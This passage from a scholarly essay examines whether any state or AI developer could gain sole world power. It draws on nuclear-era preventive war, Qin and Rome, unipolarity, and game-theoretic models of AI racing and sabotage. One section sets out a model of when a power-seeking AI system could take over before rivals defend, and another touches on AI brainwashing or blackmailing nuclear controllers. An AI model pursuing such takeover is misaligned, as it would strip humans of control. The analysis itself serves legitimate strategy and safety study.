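The order of the stages was only one reason the plan failed. The two governments were also quarrelling over Poland, Germany and Iran, and many American officials thought they needed the bomb to defend Europe. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the plan would have failed even without some of its problems, and that better diplomacy would probably not have saved it. They think it might have had a chance in very different circumstances, for instance if the two sides had been about equally strong in both nuclear and conventional forces, so that each could have given up the same things at the same time. A modern project that seeks sole power creates the same inequality that made a fair sequence so hard to find.

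### Attacks on nuclear programmes

After 1949, the question of preventive attack came up each time another country seemed close to a bomb. Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, collected the known cases from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. They compared the pairs of countries involved with pairs in which neither country did. States were more likely to attack, or seriously consider it, if the two countries had recently fought, if their foreign policies were far apart, and if the country building the bomb was highly autocratic.

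Governments have seriously considered attacking other states' nuclear programs much more often than they have attacked them. The Soviet Union considered striking China's nuclear sites in 1969, and the United States considered striking a North Korean reactor in 1994, but neither did. Several of the attacks that did happen, such as the Allied raids on heavy-water production in Norway in the Second World War, took place during wars already under way. Records of serious consideration are probably incomplete, since governments don't usually publish the plans they drop.

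In the early 1960s the United States seriously considered attacking China's nuclear programme and decided against it. The programme alarmed President Kennedy, and his officials studied sabotage and air strikes. In July 1963 he had Averell Harriman, his envoy in Moscow, find out whether the Soviet Union might help to stop China or at least accept American action, but Khrushchev wasn't interested. A State Department study in 1964 argued that a small Chinese arsenal would change the balance of power much less than people feared. That September, President Johnson's senior advisers preferred letting China test a bomb to an unprovoked attack by the United States alone, and China tested one in October. Mao's China was about as frightening a proliferator as Washington could imagine, and the two countries had fought in Korea only a decade earlier, but the feared catastrophe didn't follow.

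Israel came to the opposite decision about Iraq. In a quick raid on 7 June 1981, its aircraft destroyed the Osirak reactor near Baghdad before it had started operating. Iraq, already at war with Iran, didn't seriously retaliate, and the United Nations Security Council condemned the raid unanimously. But Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), using Iraqi sources, that the attack turned a hesitant programme into a secret and determined one. The later programme was well advanced when the Gulf War of 1991 and the inspections that followed ended it. *Historical Trends on Preemption* notes that Iraq had no nuclear weapons programme in 2003 only because it had invaded Kuwait and lost. So the raid may have delayed Iraq's programme for some time but made the later effort stronger.

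Iran had spread its facilities out and put some of them deep underground, partly with Osirak in mind. On 13 June 2025, two days before Washington and Tehran were due to hold another round of talks, Israel began attacking Iranian nuclear sites, military commanders and scientists. On 22 June American bombers struck the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and a nuclear complex at Isfahan. Iran fired missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar, and a ceasefire followed on 24 June. The attacks heavily damaged the plants. But the International Atomic Energy Agency had estimated that Iran held about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade. After the attacks Iran suspended cooperation with the agency, and inspectors could no longer verify where the uranium was.

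The target's ability to hit back explains part of the difference between these cases. China was huge, and a war with it might have brought in the Soviet Union, whereas Iraq was busy with another war and Iran's regional allies had just suffered several defeats. Another part is how dangerous leaders expected the bomb to be. Israeli leaders said that an Iraqi or Iranian bomb would threaten their country's existence, while American officials in 1964 came to think they could live with a Chinese one. A bid for sole power would frighten rivals more than any of these programmes did, but it would probably come from a country with a large nuclear arsenal. Nobody has ever tried to bomb the nuclear programme of a state that could certainly retaliate with nuclear weapons.

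### Whether rivals combine against the strongest

A rival that doesn't want to strike first may still hope to join with others to stop a bid for dominance. This has worked in Europe, where coalitions defeated Louis XIV, Napoleon and Hitler, and many scholars came to believe that states generally combine against whoever threatens to dominate them.

In *Testing Balance-of-Power Theory in World History*, William Wohlforth and eight colleagues (2007) studied eight cases from ancient and non-European systems of states, spanning more than two thousand years. They found that balance-of-power theory mostly doesn't hold outside modern Europe. One power often came to dominate the rest and stayed dominant for a long time. Where none did, alliances against the strongest state were seldom the main reason.

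The collective action problem also helped the state of Qin unify China. For generations Qin faced six major rivals that together were stronger than it was. They formed alliances several times, but Qin bribed ministers, offered separate deals and attacked its neighbours one at a time, while the allies kept hoping that somebody else would do the fighting. By 221 BC Qin had conquered all six. Rome also benefited from divided opponents in the eastern Mediterranean, where several Greek states fought on its side against Macedon. *Historical Trends on Preemption* describes the later Roman peace as the product of constant attacks on supposed threats until none were left.

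These failures count against the belief that any state which tries to dominate the world will provoke enough resistance to stop it. They also weaken part of the transition objection. If rivals are slow to organise and quick to make separate deals, a state seeking sole power might face less opposition than the theory suggests. But the transition can still be violent even when resistance fails. Qin and Rome won supremacy through long and bloody wars, with weapons that couldn't end civilisation.

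Qin and Rome were also supreme only in their own regions. Neither could reach the other, and Qin's dynasty collapsed within about fifteen years of its victory. People outside an empire could still trade with it, flee from its enemies or wait for it to decay.

### Whether American dominance brought peace

The United States became the only great power when the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, and it did not have to fight for the position. The years since are a test of whether dominance by one state tends to produce peace.

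Wohlforth argued in 1999 that America's lead was so large that no other major power could hope to challenge it successfully, which removed an old cause of war, the struggle over who leads. He also argued that the United States had the means and the motive to calm regional quarrels, and that weaker states had reason to join it because they stood to lose so much by opposing it. A defender of world authority could argue further that if an incomplete advantage calms the great powers, a complete one should calm everyone.

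Monteiro, in *Unrest Assured*, replies that the period was far from peaceful. The United States fought wars over Kuwait in 1991 and Kosovo in 1999, in Afghanistan from 2001 and in Iraq from 2003. It was at war for 13 of the 22 years after the Cold War, which he says ended in 1989. Those two decades made up less than 10% of the country's history but more than 25% of its time at war.

He argues that a world with one great power, though free of wars between great powers, produces other kinds of war. If the dominant state tries to preserve the existing order or change it in its own favour, it will tend to fight weaker states that resist. If it loses interest in the rest of the world, the others will tend to fight among themselves. In his scheme, weak countries can deter the dominant state only if they have nuclear weapons. A weak country that fears an attack therefore has a reason to want a bomb,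 which gives the dominant state a reason to attack before the weak country gets one.

Monteiro's figures are weaker evidence than they seem. By his dates, the war in Afghanistan alone accounts for 11 of the 13 years, and it began after a terrorist attack on American soil, which might also have happened in a world of several great powers. He counts a year of air strikes on Serbia the same as a year of the Second World War. His figures also measure how often one country was fighting rather than how many people died in wars worldwide, which is the question here. Monteiro doesn't claim that a world with one great power is more violent than a world with two or several, and he says the period is too short to test a theory of this kind.

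Wohlforth's argument also has a gap, because nuclear weapons could instead explain the peace between great powers. They had already kept that peace for more than forty years before 1991, while there were still two superpowers.

Both men describe something much weaker than a world authority. Monteiro's definition of a unipolar world requires that other states can still act for themselves, and he says his theory would no longer apply if one state controlled how all the others behave abroad. He also leaves out the years of the atomic monopoly, because Soviet strength on land balanced American power. So the wars he counts may happen because a state is strong enough to punish disobedience but too weak to prevent it. A true world authority might face fewer such wars, but a country on its way to becoming one would have to pass through this stage.

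### Dominance that wouldn't end

Governments have considered preventive attacks on dangerous programmes many times, and have sometimes carried them out. More often they decided to wait, and the results were usually better than the advocates of war had predicted. In 1948 Russell thought the only possibilities were an early war, a later war or submission. Perkins observes that Russell left out peaceful coexistence, though he had suggested something like it in 1945.

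But coexistence was possible because the Soviet Union could catch up. In all these cases, a government that chose not to attack kept some hope of a better position later. Stalin could expect to have his own bomb within a few years, and American officials in 1964 still had an arsenal far larger than anything China could build. No state has had to decide whether to attack a rival that was about to gain permanent control of the world. A state in that position would have much less to gain by waiting than Stalin or Johnson did, so their restraint is only weak evidence of what it would do.

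## Whether advanced AI could give one actor sole power

Advanced AI is now the most discussed route to permanent control of the world, mainly because it might speed up its own development. A good enough AI could help its owners build a better one, so their lead might grow. By contrast, America's atomic bombs didn't help its physicists invent the next weapon any faster, and the American monopoly lasted only four years.

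*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into three camps. People who hold the "dominance doctrine" expect the first actor with superintelligence to gain a decisive strategic advantage. People who hold the "extinction doctrine" expect equally fast progress but think humans would lose control of the AI. People who hold the "replacement doctrine" expect AI to take over a lot of human work without overturning the balance of power. So a government or company could gain sole power this way only if AI became strong enough to defeat everyone else's defences and its owners could still control it.

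### How a small lead could grow

If AI systems could do nearly all the work of improving AI, progress would no longer depend on how fast human experts can think. Shortages of chips or electricity might still slow it, but Amadori and colleagues note that AI could ease these too, for example by designing more efficient chips.

An invented example shows how automating research could widen a lead. Two companies each make one year of progress per year, measured at today's speed, and one is six months ahead. The leader then automates its research and starts to make ten years of progress per year. By the time the follower reaches the same point six months later, the leader has made five more years of progress. Its lead has grown tenfold, although the follower is still six months behind by the calendar.

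If both companies then continue at the same speed, the lead stays at five years of progress. It keeps growing if each improvement speeds up the next, as the dominance doctrine assumes, and shrinks if discoveries become harder. Either way, the leader has at least six months with a far better AI than anyone else. This is why Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom Amadori and colleagues quote, thinks a lead of only months could be decisive.

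There is some evidence that AI has begun to help with AI research. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese developers have all said their models already speed up their research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. But Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, and people still supervised the work.

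AI capabilities have risen quickly but fairly steadily on the Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many tests. The best score rose by about 14 points a year from September 2024 to September 2026. This is decent evidence that AI is not yet speeding up its own development in a runaway process, since capabilities should then be rising faster and faster. The steady rise could mean that AI contributes little to the research so far, or that it contributes a lot while the remaining problems get harder. It is little evidence of what would happen if AI could do all the research.

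### From better AI to dominance

A company or country with a much better AI would still have to turn it into power that others couldn't resist. The most obvious way is to build new weapons. Amadori and colleagues list novel weapons of mass destruction, huge swarms of coordinated drones, cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate, and "fog-of-war machines" that make battlefield information untrustworthy. They also quote Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors, who think the only country with superintelligence might overwhelm others as the conquistadors overwhelmed the Aztecs. The comparison is a little misleading, because many thousands of local allies and a smallpox epidemic also helped the Spaniards.

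A leading country could also outgrow everyone else without attacking anyone. Suppose a country produces a quarter of the world's output and grows by 30% a year, while the rest of the world grows by 3%. It would outproduce the rest of the world combined after about five years, and produce nine tenths of the world's output after about fourteen. If it doubled its output every year, it would reach nine tenths in about five years. Such growth would be extraordinarily fast by historical standards, but rivals would still have several years to copy the technology, steal it or form alliances.

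Nuclear-armed rivals could still resist, so to gain sole power by force the leader would have to stop nearly all their nuclear weapons, before launch or in flight. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to make this possible. Better sensors would help find and hit missiles, and robot factories might build thousands of interceptors for each missile. He writes that the military advantage would be "decisive even against nuclear deterrents".

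### A race between attack and defence

In each case the leader has to act before its rivals are ready. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in *The Polarity Problem*, built a simple model of this race for AI systems that seek power for themselves. It has four quantities, all measured in time:

- Takeoff time runs from when a system comes into existence until it is acting on its own and able to plan and carry out an attack or a defence.
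- Lag is the time between the start of the leader's takeoff and the start of the follower's.
- Attack time is how long the leader needs after takeoff to plan and carry out an attack.
- Defence time is how long the follower needs after takeoff to plan and carry out a defence.

Counting from the start of the leader's takeoff, the attack comes after takeoff time + attack time. The defence is ready after lag + takeoff time + defence time. Takeoff takes equally long for both systems, so it cancels out, and the leader takes over if:

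attack time < lag + defence time

Suppose an attack takes 6 months and a defence takes 3. If the follower finishes its takeoff 4 months after the leader, its defence is ready 7 months after the leader's takeoff ends, a month too late. If the lag is 2 months, the defence is ready after 5 months and the attack fails. A slower takeoff would make no difference, because it would delay both sides equally.

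Nobody knows the real values, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein show how to work with probabilities. Someone who expects the lag to last months, and attacks and defences to take only days, might put the chance of a takeover at 92% or more. In another of their examples, the lag averages 15 units of time, an attack takes about 30 and a defence about 3, which makes the chance of a takeover about 0.3%.

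They lean towards values that favour the leader, partly because of how cyberattacks work. If an attacker and a defender can each find only one flaw in the defender's software, they will probably find different flaws, and the attack will succeed. But if the defender has the resources to find and repair nearly all the flaws, the attack will probably fail. So a well-resourced follower might do much better than this argument suggests.

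The basic model is deliberately crude. It has only two systems, and both know which one is ahead. The leader always attacks as soon as it can, and the follower always defends as soon as it can. They meet only once, can't bargain, and choose without seeing the other's choice. An attack always fails if the target has completed its defence and always succeeds otherwise. When Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein relax some of these assumptions, the leader's prospects get worse. A system that isn't sure it is ahead has more reason to defend itself, and a system with many rivals has to defeat all of them.

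The analysis changes more if the competitors are states instead of AI systems. A state that owns AI would probably have to build and deploy weapons before it could attack, which could take years. Suppose the leader needs 36 months to build a missile shield. A rival is 7 months behind and needs 12 months to hide more of its missiles and develop other ways to deliver them. The rival is ready after 19 months, well before the shield is. If AI-run factories cut the leader's time to 18 months, the shield is ready a month before the rival is.

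But a state can start to defend itself before it has an equally good AI. If the rival sees what the leader is building after 3 months and immediately starts work on a defence, it is ready after 15 months and the leader fails again. Nuclear-armed states also already have a defence. States can negotiate, find allies and fight more than once, and one that survives an attack can retaliate. The model's simple rule therefore probably makes a takeover look easier than it would be, though its central point about timing still holds.

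### Whether several superintelligences would be safer than one

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively think that a multipolar world of superintelligences would be safer for humanity than a unipolar one. In their example, each new system has a 10% chance of being aligned with human values. If one system defeated all the others, humanity would have about a 10% chance of an aligned ruler. If many systems coexisted, about a tenth of them would be aligned, and people could also gain influence by joining coalitions, as small states do.

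This comparison depends on the systems being fairly independent. With ten independent systems, the chance that at least one is aligned is about 65% (1 − 0.9^10). If all ten developers use the same methods and make the same mistake, the chance could be as low as 10%, the same as for a single system. One aligned system might also not help much if the other nine worked together against it.

Several superintelligences could also fight one another for a long time and kill people. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that if such conflict were likely enough, gambling on a single system might be safer. Their argument is strongest if the systems would lose less by trading and compromising than by fighting.

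### How large the present leads are

The best American developers are close together, and the lead changes hands often. When the testing company Artificial Analysis announced version 4.3 of its Intelligence Index in September 2026, the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI were level at 53 points. By November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. OpenAI, Google and Meta were all between it and the leading Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 47. (Artificial Analysis had recently changed its methods again, so the September and November scores are not directly comparable.)

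Estimates usually put China months behind the United States in AI. From 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months on Epoch AI's index, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. In 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an American government agency, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind and said the gap was widening, but according to The Decoder, Artificial Analysis's index showed a fairly constant gap. Tom's Hardware reports an Epoch estimate of six to seven months between the Chinese model GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5, and warns that the Chinese lag could reach nine months.

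Other comparisons make the gap look tiny. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports an October 2026 Bloomberg Intelligence analysis in which DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 on LiveBench, a set of tests, and Anthropic's model scored 83.4. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* also found that the gap between the top American and Chinese models had almost closed, though it warned of growing doubts about how reliable such tests are. These findings don't necessarily contradict the estimates in months. If the best models already answer most of a test's questions correctly, a model several months older may score only slightly lower.

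Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, whereas the owner of a closed model controls access to it. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. In July, NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reported that the UK's AI Security Institute put leading Chinese open models four to seven months behind the best closed models, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

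If a seven-month lag carried over to rival superintelligences, the leader in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model would take over whenever its attack took less than seven months plus the follower's defence time. But estimates of the lag mostly compare released AI systems. A company might keep a much better system to itself, and the lag in reaching fully automated research could differ greatly from the lag on today's tests.

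### Why a better score is not military power

A benchmark measures how well a model does on a set of tasks, usually ones that are easy to grade. It doesn't measure how many copies of the model a country can run, how many drones its factories can make, or whether its officers know how to use them. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports that American private investment in AI is about 23 times China's, but China installs industrial robots at nine times the American rate and leads in energy infrastructure. So the country with the best model might not be the first to mass-produce weapons from the model's designs.

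Two models with similar scores can also differ greatly in military usefulness. Suppose they differ by 3% on a general test, but only one can find a way into the other side's air-defence network. That ability could matter more in a war than everything the test measures. A small benchmark gap is therefore good evidence that a rival is close behind in general ability, but it is a poor guide to who would win a war.

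### Why a lead might not be enough

In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon doubts that AI could undo the effects of nuclear weapons. His example is North Korea, which has 7% of America's population and a minuscule economy, but whose nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Faster growth would therefore not allow a country to conquer a nuclear-armed rival. Fearon compares conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. Conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a risk of nuclear war, and the weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome.

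To escape retaliation, an attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried weapons at the same moment. If a rival has 200 hidden weapons and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, the chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. To be 99% sure of destroying all 200, the attacker would have to reduce the chance of missing each one to about 1 in 20,000. Fearon adds that nobody could test such an attack in advance, so even a superintelligence would struggle to estimate its chance of success.

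That calculation treats every weapon as a separate target, but one flaw in a command network might disable many at once. Fearon replies that states can isolate these networks more strictly from outside computers, and that they would be disabled only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. He thinks a perfect missile defence would be even harder than a disarming strike. A rival could use decoys or missiles that change course unpredictably, or smuggle small bombs into the attacker's cities.

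People who expect a decisive strategic advantage can answer that Fearon judges superintelligence by what human engineers can imagine. He does consider some of the more extreme possibilities, and concedes that he doesn't know what anyone could do against an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people who control nuclear weapons. But he objects that nobody can usefully discuss policy if the other side may assume any ability at all. That is a reasonable complaint about method, but it doesn't show that such abilities are impossible.

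They can also point out that Fearon's countermeasures, such as hiding more submarines or building new kinds of missile, could take years, and a leader with automated factories might move faster. Fearon accepts that response time could matter for conventional weapons. But governments that prepare before a threat arrives are much harder to surprise, and Russia has already worked on a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently because of American missile defences.

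Manufacturing and organisation are also obstacles for the leader. An AI might design an excellent drone swarm, but people would still have to build production lines, obtain materials, train units and settle many small disputes about how to use it. Fearon thinks these organisational problems could matter more than the AI itself. People who believe AI could give a decisive advantage expect robots to do most of this work. If they are right, the decisive lead might be in automated industry, which is harder to hide than a computer program and slower to build.

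A follower can also shorten its lag by copying. If it steals a model, it skips most of the development work, although it still needs enough chips to run the model. In the earlier example, where the attack takes 6 months and the defence takes 3, a theft that cut the lag from 4 months to 1 would mean the defence was ready after 4 months instead of 7. A more common method is distillation, in which developers train a model on the answers of a better one. Many people believe that Chinese companies have relied on distillation, though several of the companies deny it.

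Leaders can make copying harder. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic has strengthened its defences against distillation and that the United States has tightened its rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies. A leader could also stop selling access to its best system, though it would lose the income that helps pay for the next one. How fast rivals could then catch up would depend on their own researchers and chips, and on how much they had already copied.

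Even a leader that solved all these problems might prefer not to attack the few states that could still destroy its cities. It could leave them alone and dominate space and most of the world's economy. Those states would be too weak to displace it, but it couldn't force them to give up their weapons, which is one of the main things people want a world authority to do.

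## Whether states would attack a rival's AI programme

A government has to decide whether to let a rival's AI project continue even if it can't tell whether the project will succeed. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argued that if any state made an aggressive bid for sole power through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They called this "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither superpower would start a nuclear war because neither would survive it.

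### How the threat of sabotage could keep the peace

Rivals could begin by spying on the project to learn how far it had got. They could then break into its computers, or corrupt a model so that it didn't work. In more extreme cases, according to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), they could destroy data centres (the buildings full of chips where developers train and run AI) or the factories that supply the chips. Hendrycks and his co-authors treat physical attacks as a last resort.

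Rival states might attack an AI programme because they fear the advantage it would bring its owners, or because they fear the owners will lose control of the AI. The second fear would give them a reason to attack even if they trusted the owners completely, so a sincere attempt to create a benevolent world authority could still provoke sabotage.

The threat of attack could stabilise relations without anyone carrying it out, because a project that rivals will wreck isn't worth starting. Suppose a project costs 20 and would be worth 100 if it succeeded. If rivals have a 90% chance of stopping it, its expected value is 0.1 × 100 − 20 = −10, and a rational government would not start it. Hendrycks and his co-authors think sabotage is easy enough that the AI superpowers already deter one another in this way. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* more cautiously calls such a regime a possible default.

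If they are right, no state could gain sole power by building superintelligence, but the attempt needn't end in a great war, because governments would foresee the sabotage and stop early.

The comparison with nuclear weapons is loose, though. A country that threatens nuclear retaliation has to carry out the threat only after an enemy attacks, whereas under MAIM it has to attack first, in peacetime. The nuclear balance is also most stable when both sides' missiles are safe from attack, while MAIM works only as long as everyone's AI projects remain easy to wreck.

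### Why the threat might fail

Developers have good reasons to make their projects harder to sabotage, since the same defences keep out thieves and other criminals. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) expect security to improve a lot. They argue that if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, and that this would be dangerously unstable. A government that had counted on a deniable cyberattack would have to choose between launching a missile strike on a rival and doing nothing.

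A developer could also spread its computing over many sites, some of them in allied countries, so that no single strike would stop the work. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, think a project to build superintelligence would need the largest data centres, which are hard to hide, though they concede this could change if developers learned to train such a system across scattered sites or with much less computing. Strict secrecy, by contrast, tends to concentrate a project in a few guarded places, where one attack could destroy more of it.

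Rivals would also have to agree on what counts as a bid for sole power. Estimates of what an AI can do are imprecise and often wrong, as Rendall and colleagues point out, whereas it was fairly clear in 1962 whether there were Soviet missiles in Cuba. Suppose one government warns that it will act if another's AI doubles the speed of AI research. The developer may honestly measure an 80% increase while its rival honestly estimates 120%. A developer could also approach that threshold in steps, each too small to justify a war.

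Sabotage may only delay a rival's programme. If the leader is seven months ahead and an attack sets it back by a year, its rival is then five months ahead, and the former leader has the same reason to attack. Repeated sabotage could hold both sides back indefinitely, which is roughly what MAIM's supporters want. But if each round had a 5% chance of escalating into war, the chance of at least one war in ten rounds would be about 40% (1 − 0.95^10). The victim might also respond as Iraq did after Osirak, with a more secret and more determined programme.

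The most serious difficulty is the danger of attacking a nuclear power. Michael Mazarr of the research organisation RAND argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that a threat to attack such a rival's AI programme isn't credible unless the state making it is ready to use nuclear weapons. If he is right, the rival will ignore the threat and continue its programme. Mazarr would rather rely on restraint, reassurance and resilience than on threats of preventive war.

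Katzke and Futerman are less convinced that nuclear weapons would deter a rival. They think a rival might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons against a few important sites, expecting the victim to keep the war limited because both sides would want to avoid a nuclear exchange. Having a non-nuclear option could even make an attack more likely, because it looks safer. Both arguments can be right about different weapons. China or the United States would plausibly try to hack the other's AI project, but it's much harder to believe that either would bomb the other's mainland. Hacking alone, however, might not stop the project.

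### What would push a government to attack

In *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a report for RAND, Burdette and Demelash set out a framework for judging when a government would attack. The newsletter writer and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark quotes its four variables in *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025):

- what kind of shift in the balance of power the government expects
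- how well the different ways of preventing it would work
- how much each of them would cost
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable anyway.

Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that a rival's AI project will give the rival sole power. It counts that outcome as a loss of 100, so its expected loss from the project is 20. It counts a nuclear war as a loss of 300. A cyberattack would reduce the expected loss from the project by a quarter, or 5, but add a 1% risk of nuclear war, which is an expected loss of 3. The government would therefore go ahead. Missile strikes would halve the expected loss from the project, a reduction of 10, but add a 10% risk of nuclear war, which is an expected loss of 30, so the government would not launch them.

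Now suppose its leaders come to believe they face an 8% risk of nuclear war with this rival whatever they do. The missile strikes then add only two percentage points to the risk. Their expected harm is 6 and their benefit is still 10, so the government launches them even though nothing about the AI project has changed.

The shift in power expected from AGI (AI that matches capable humans at nearly all cognitive work) depends heavily on what leaders believe. Burdette and Demelash find an attack most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, expect these changes to come quickly, and expect the first country's advantage to last.

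The other three variables mostly favour restraint between the United States and China. Sabotage might only delay a rival's programme, and open attacks could lead to the destruction of whole cities. Leaders who have lived with a nuclear rival for decades also know that war isn't inevitable, though a long crisis over Taiwan might change their minds.

Burdette and Demelash examine three scenarios in which the pressure might lead to preventive war, and conclude that such a war is unlikely in absolute terms. They also conclude that a state would be more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one.

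A state that already had AGI may be more likely to attack than one that was behind, even though the state behind has more to fear. The state behind would have to risk war over a forecast, whereas the leader would know what the technology could do and might use it to make an attack easier and more effective. The leader would also be attacking a weaker opponent. In the years after 1945, most of the people who talked about preventive war were likewise on the side that had the bomb.

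For anyone hoping to build a world authority, this means that part of the danger comes later. Even if no rival attacked the project before it was finished, its owners would have to stop everyone else from finishing a similar one. If a rival refused to stop, they would have to allow a competitor or use force, which might mean starting the kind of war the authority was intended to end.

### Why racing gives rivals a reason to attack

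Some Americans want their country to build superintelligence before China does. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. Katzke and Futerman argue that the usual case for such a race assumes that the first state to build superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, care above all about their own survival, and understand what superintelligence would mean.

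They argue that anyone who accepts these assumptions should expect the race to provoke an attack, though they don't defend the assumptions themselves. A rational Chinese government that understood superintelligence would see that an American system could make China's nuclear deterrent useless. It would have to act before the project was finished, because a decisive American advantage would leave it unable to protect itself afterwards.

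Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States might avoid a Chinese attack on its AI programme. China's leaders might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then they wouldn't be racing to build it, and the United States wouldn't need to race them. The United States might hide its progress, but its buildings, electricity use and researchers' movements would probably reveal it. Or China might hold back because it expected to win the race, but then the race would be very close, and the leader couldn't slow down for safety without risking its lead.

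Espionage creates a further problem for the leader. If China can steal the American system, it keeps up and the lead disappears, but security good enough to prevent the theft gives China more reason to attack.

The argument is strong against people who would race only out of fear, but weaker against someone who wants sole power to end war, because that person has a motive to race even if China's leaders are paying no attention. It also assumes that a belief strong enough to justify a race is strong enough to justify an attack. A research programme can make sense on a 20% chance that superintelligence will be decisive, but bombing a nuclear power on the same chance is a much worse bet, as the missile example showed. So two governments could rationally race for years without either attacking.

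### What a state gains by racing

Whether states could stop racing depends partly on how much they would gain by winning. Katzke and Futerman think winning would be bad even for the winner. A superintelligence able to defeat every army would have to improve very fast, so its owners would have little time to learn how to control it, and losing control would be disastrous. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge could overthrow their own government, so the United States might beat China but lose its democracy.

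They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each state would rather hold back if it believed that the other would too. They give these payoffs to each state:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 10 | 0 |
| **Race** | 2 | 1 |

(Their own table makes sense only if the column player's number comes first. In the usual order, holding back would be better whatever the rival did, and there would be no dilemma.)

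If the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10 and racing is worth 2. If the rival races, holding back is worth 0 and racing is worth 1. Neither state can do better by changing its choice alone when both hold back or both race, so both outcomes are Nash equilibria. If a state thinks there is a chance q that its rival will hold back, holding back is worth 10q and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q. Holding back is therefore better if q is above one ninth, which is why Katzke and Futerman think monitoring could be good enough even if it is far from perfect.

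*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by three other RAND researchers (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), presents a model that can lead to either a race or mutual caution. In the basic game, two countries choose at the same time between a cautious pace and a faster, riskier one, and exactly one of them will develop AGI. That country receives A and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance is x, which is less than a half. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents dangers such as war, misuse or loss of control.

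A country that accelerates alone raises its expected reward by (0.5 − x)(A − B) but loses c. If the gain is larger than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, though both would do better if both were cautious. If the gain is smaller than c, it is a coordination game with the same two equilibria as the trust dilemma.

For example, if A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3, the gain from accelerating alone is 0.2 × 80 = 16. The table gives one country's expected payoffs for shared costs of 10 and 30.

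| | Other country is cautious | Other country accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Cautious, cost 10** | 60 | 34 |
| **Accelerate, cost 10** | 66 | 50 |
| **Cautious, cost 30** | 60 | 14 |
| **Accelerate, cost 30** | 46 | 30 |

At a shared cost of 10, a country always does better by accelerating. At 30, it does better by being cautious only if the chance that the other country will be cautious is above 16/30, or about 53%. To lower that threshold to the one ninth in Katzke and Futerman's example, the shared cost would have to be 144, which is more than the whole value of being first.

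The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much each outcome is worth. Katzke and Futerman consider a race so dangerous that they value winning it alone at 2, against 10 for mutual restraint. A government that trusted its engineers and its own good intentions might value winning at 12, which would turn the trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma. The people who most want to build a benevolent world authority presumably value winning highly, so they would be among the hardest to persuade to hold back.

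Restraint also gets harder as AGI comes closer. In one version of Abraham and colleagues' model, each country chooses a pace and keeps to it over many rounds. AGI has the same chance of arriving in each round, and in rounds without it the countries still earn something from ordinary progress in AI. When the shared cost is 10, accelerating alone brings a net gain of 16 − 10 = 6. If each round is a year and AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each, mutual caution is stable as long as a cautious country earns at least 0.67 more a year from ordinary AI than it would by accelerating (0.1/0.9 × 6). If the chance is 50%, it has to earn at least 6 more.

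Neither model lets a country attack the other. Both include the danger of war only as something that makes racing less attractive. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) adds sabotage and pre-emptive strikes. In its simplest game, the United States and China would both grow fastest by cooperating, but sabotage is each one's best choice whatever the other does, so both sabotage. This is a gloomier outcome than under MAIM, where the threat of sabotage is supposed to prevent the project without any sabotage taking place.

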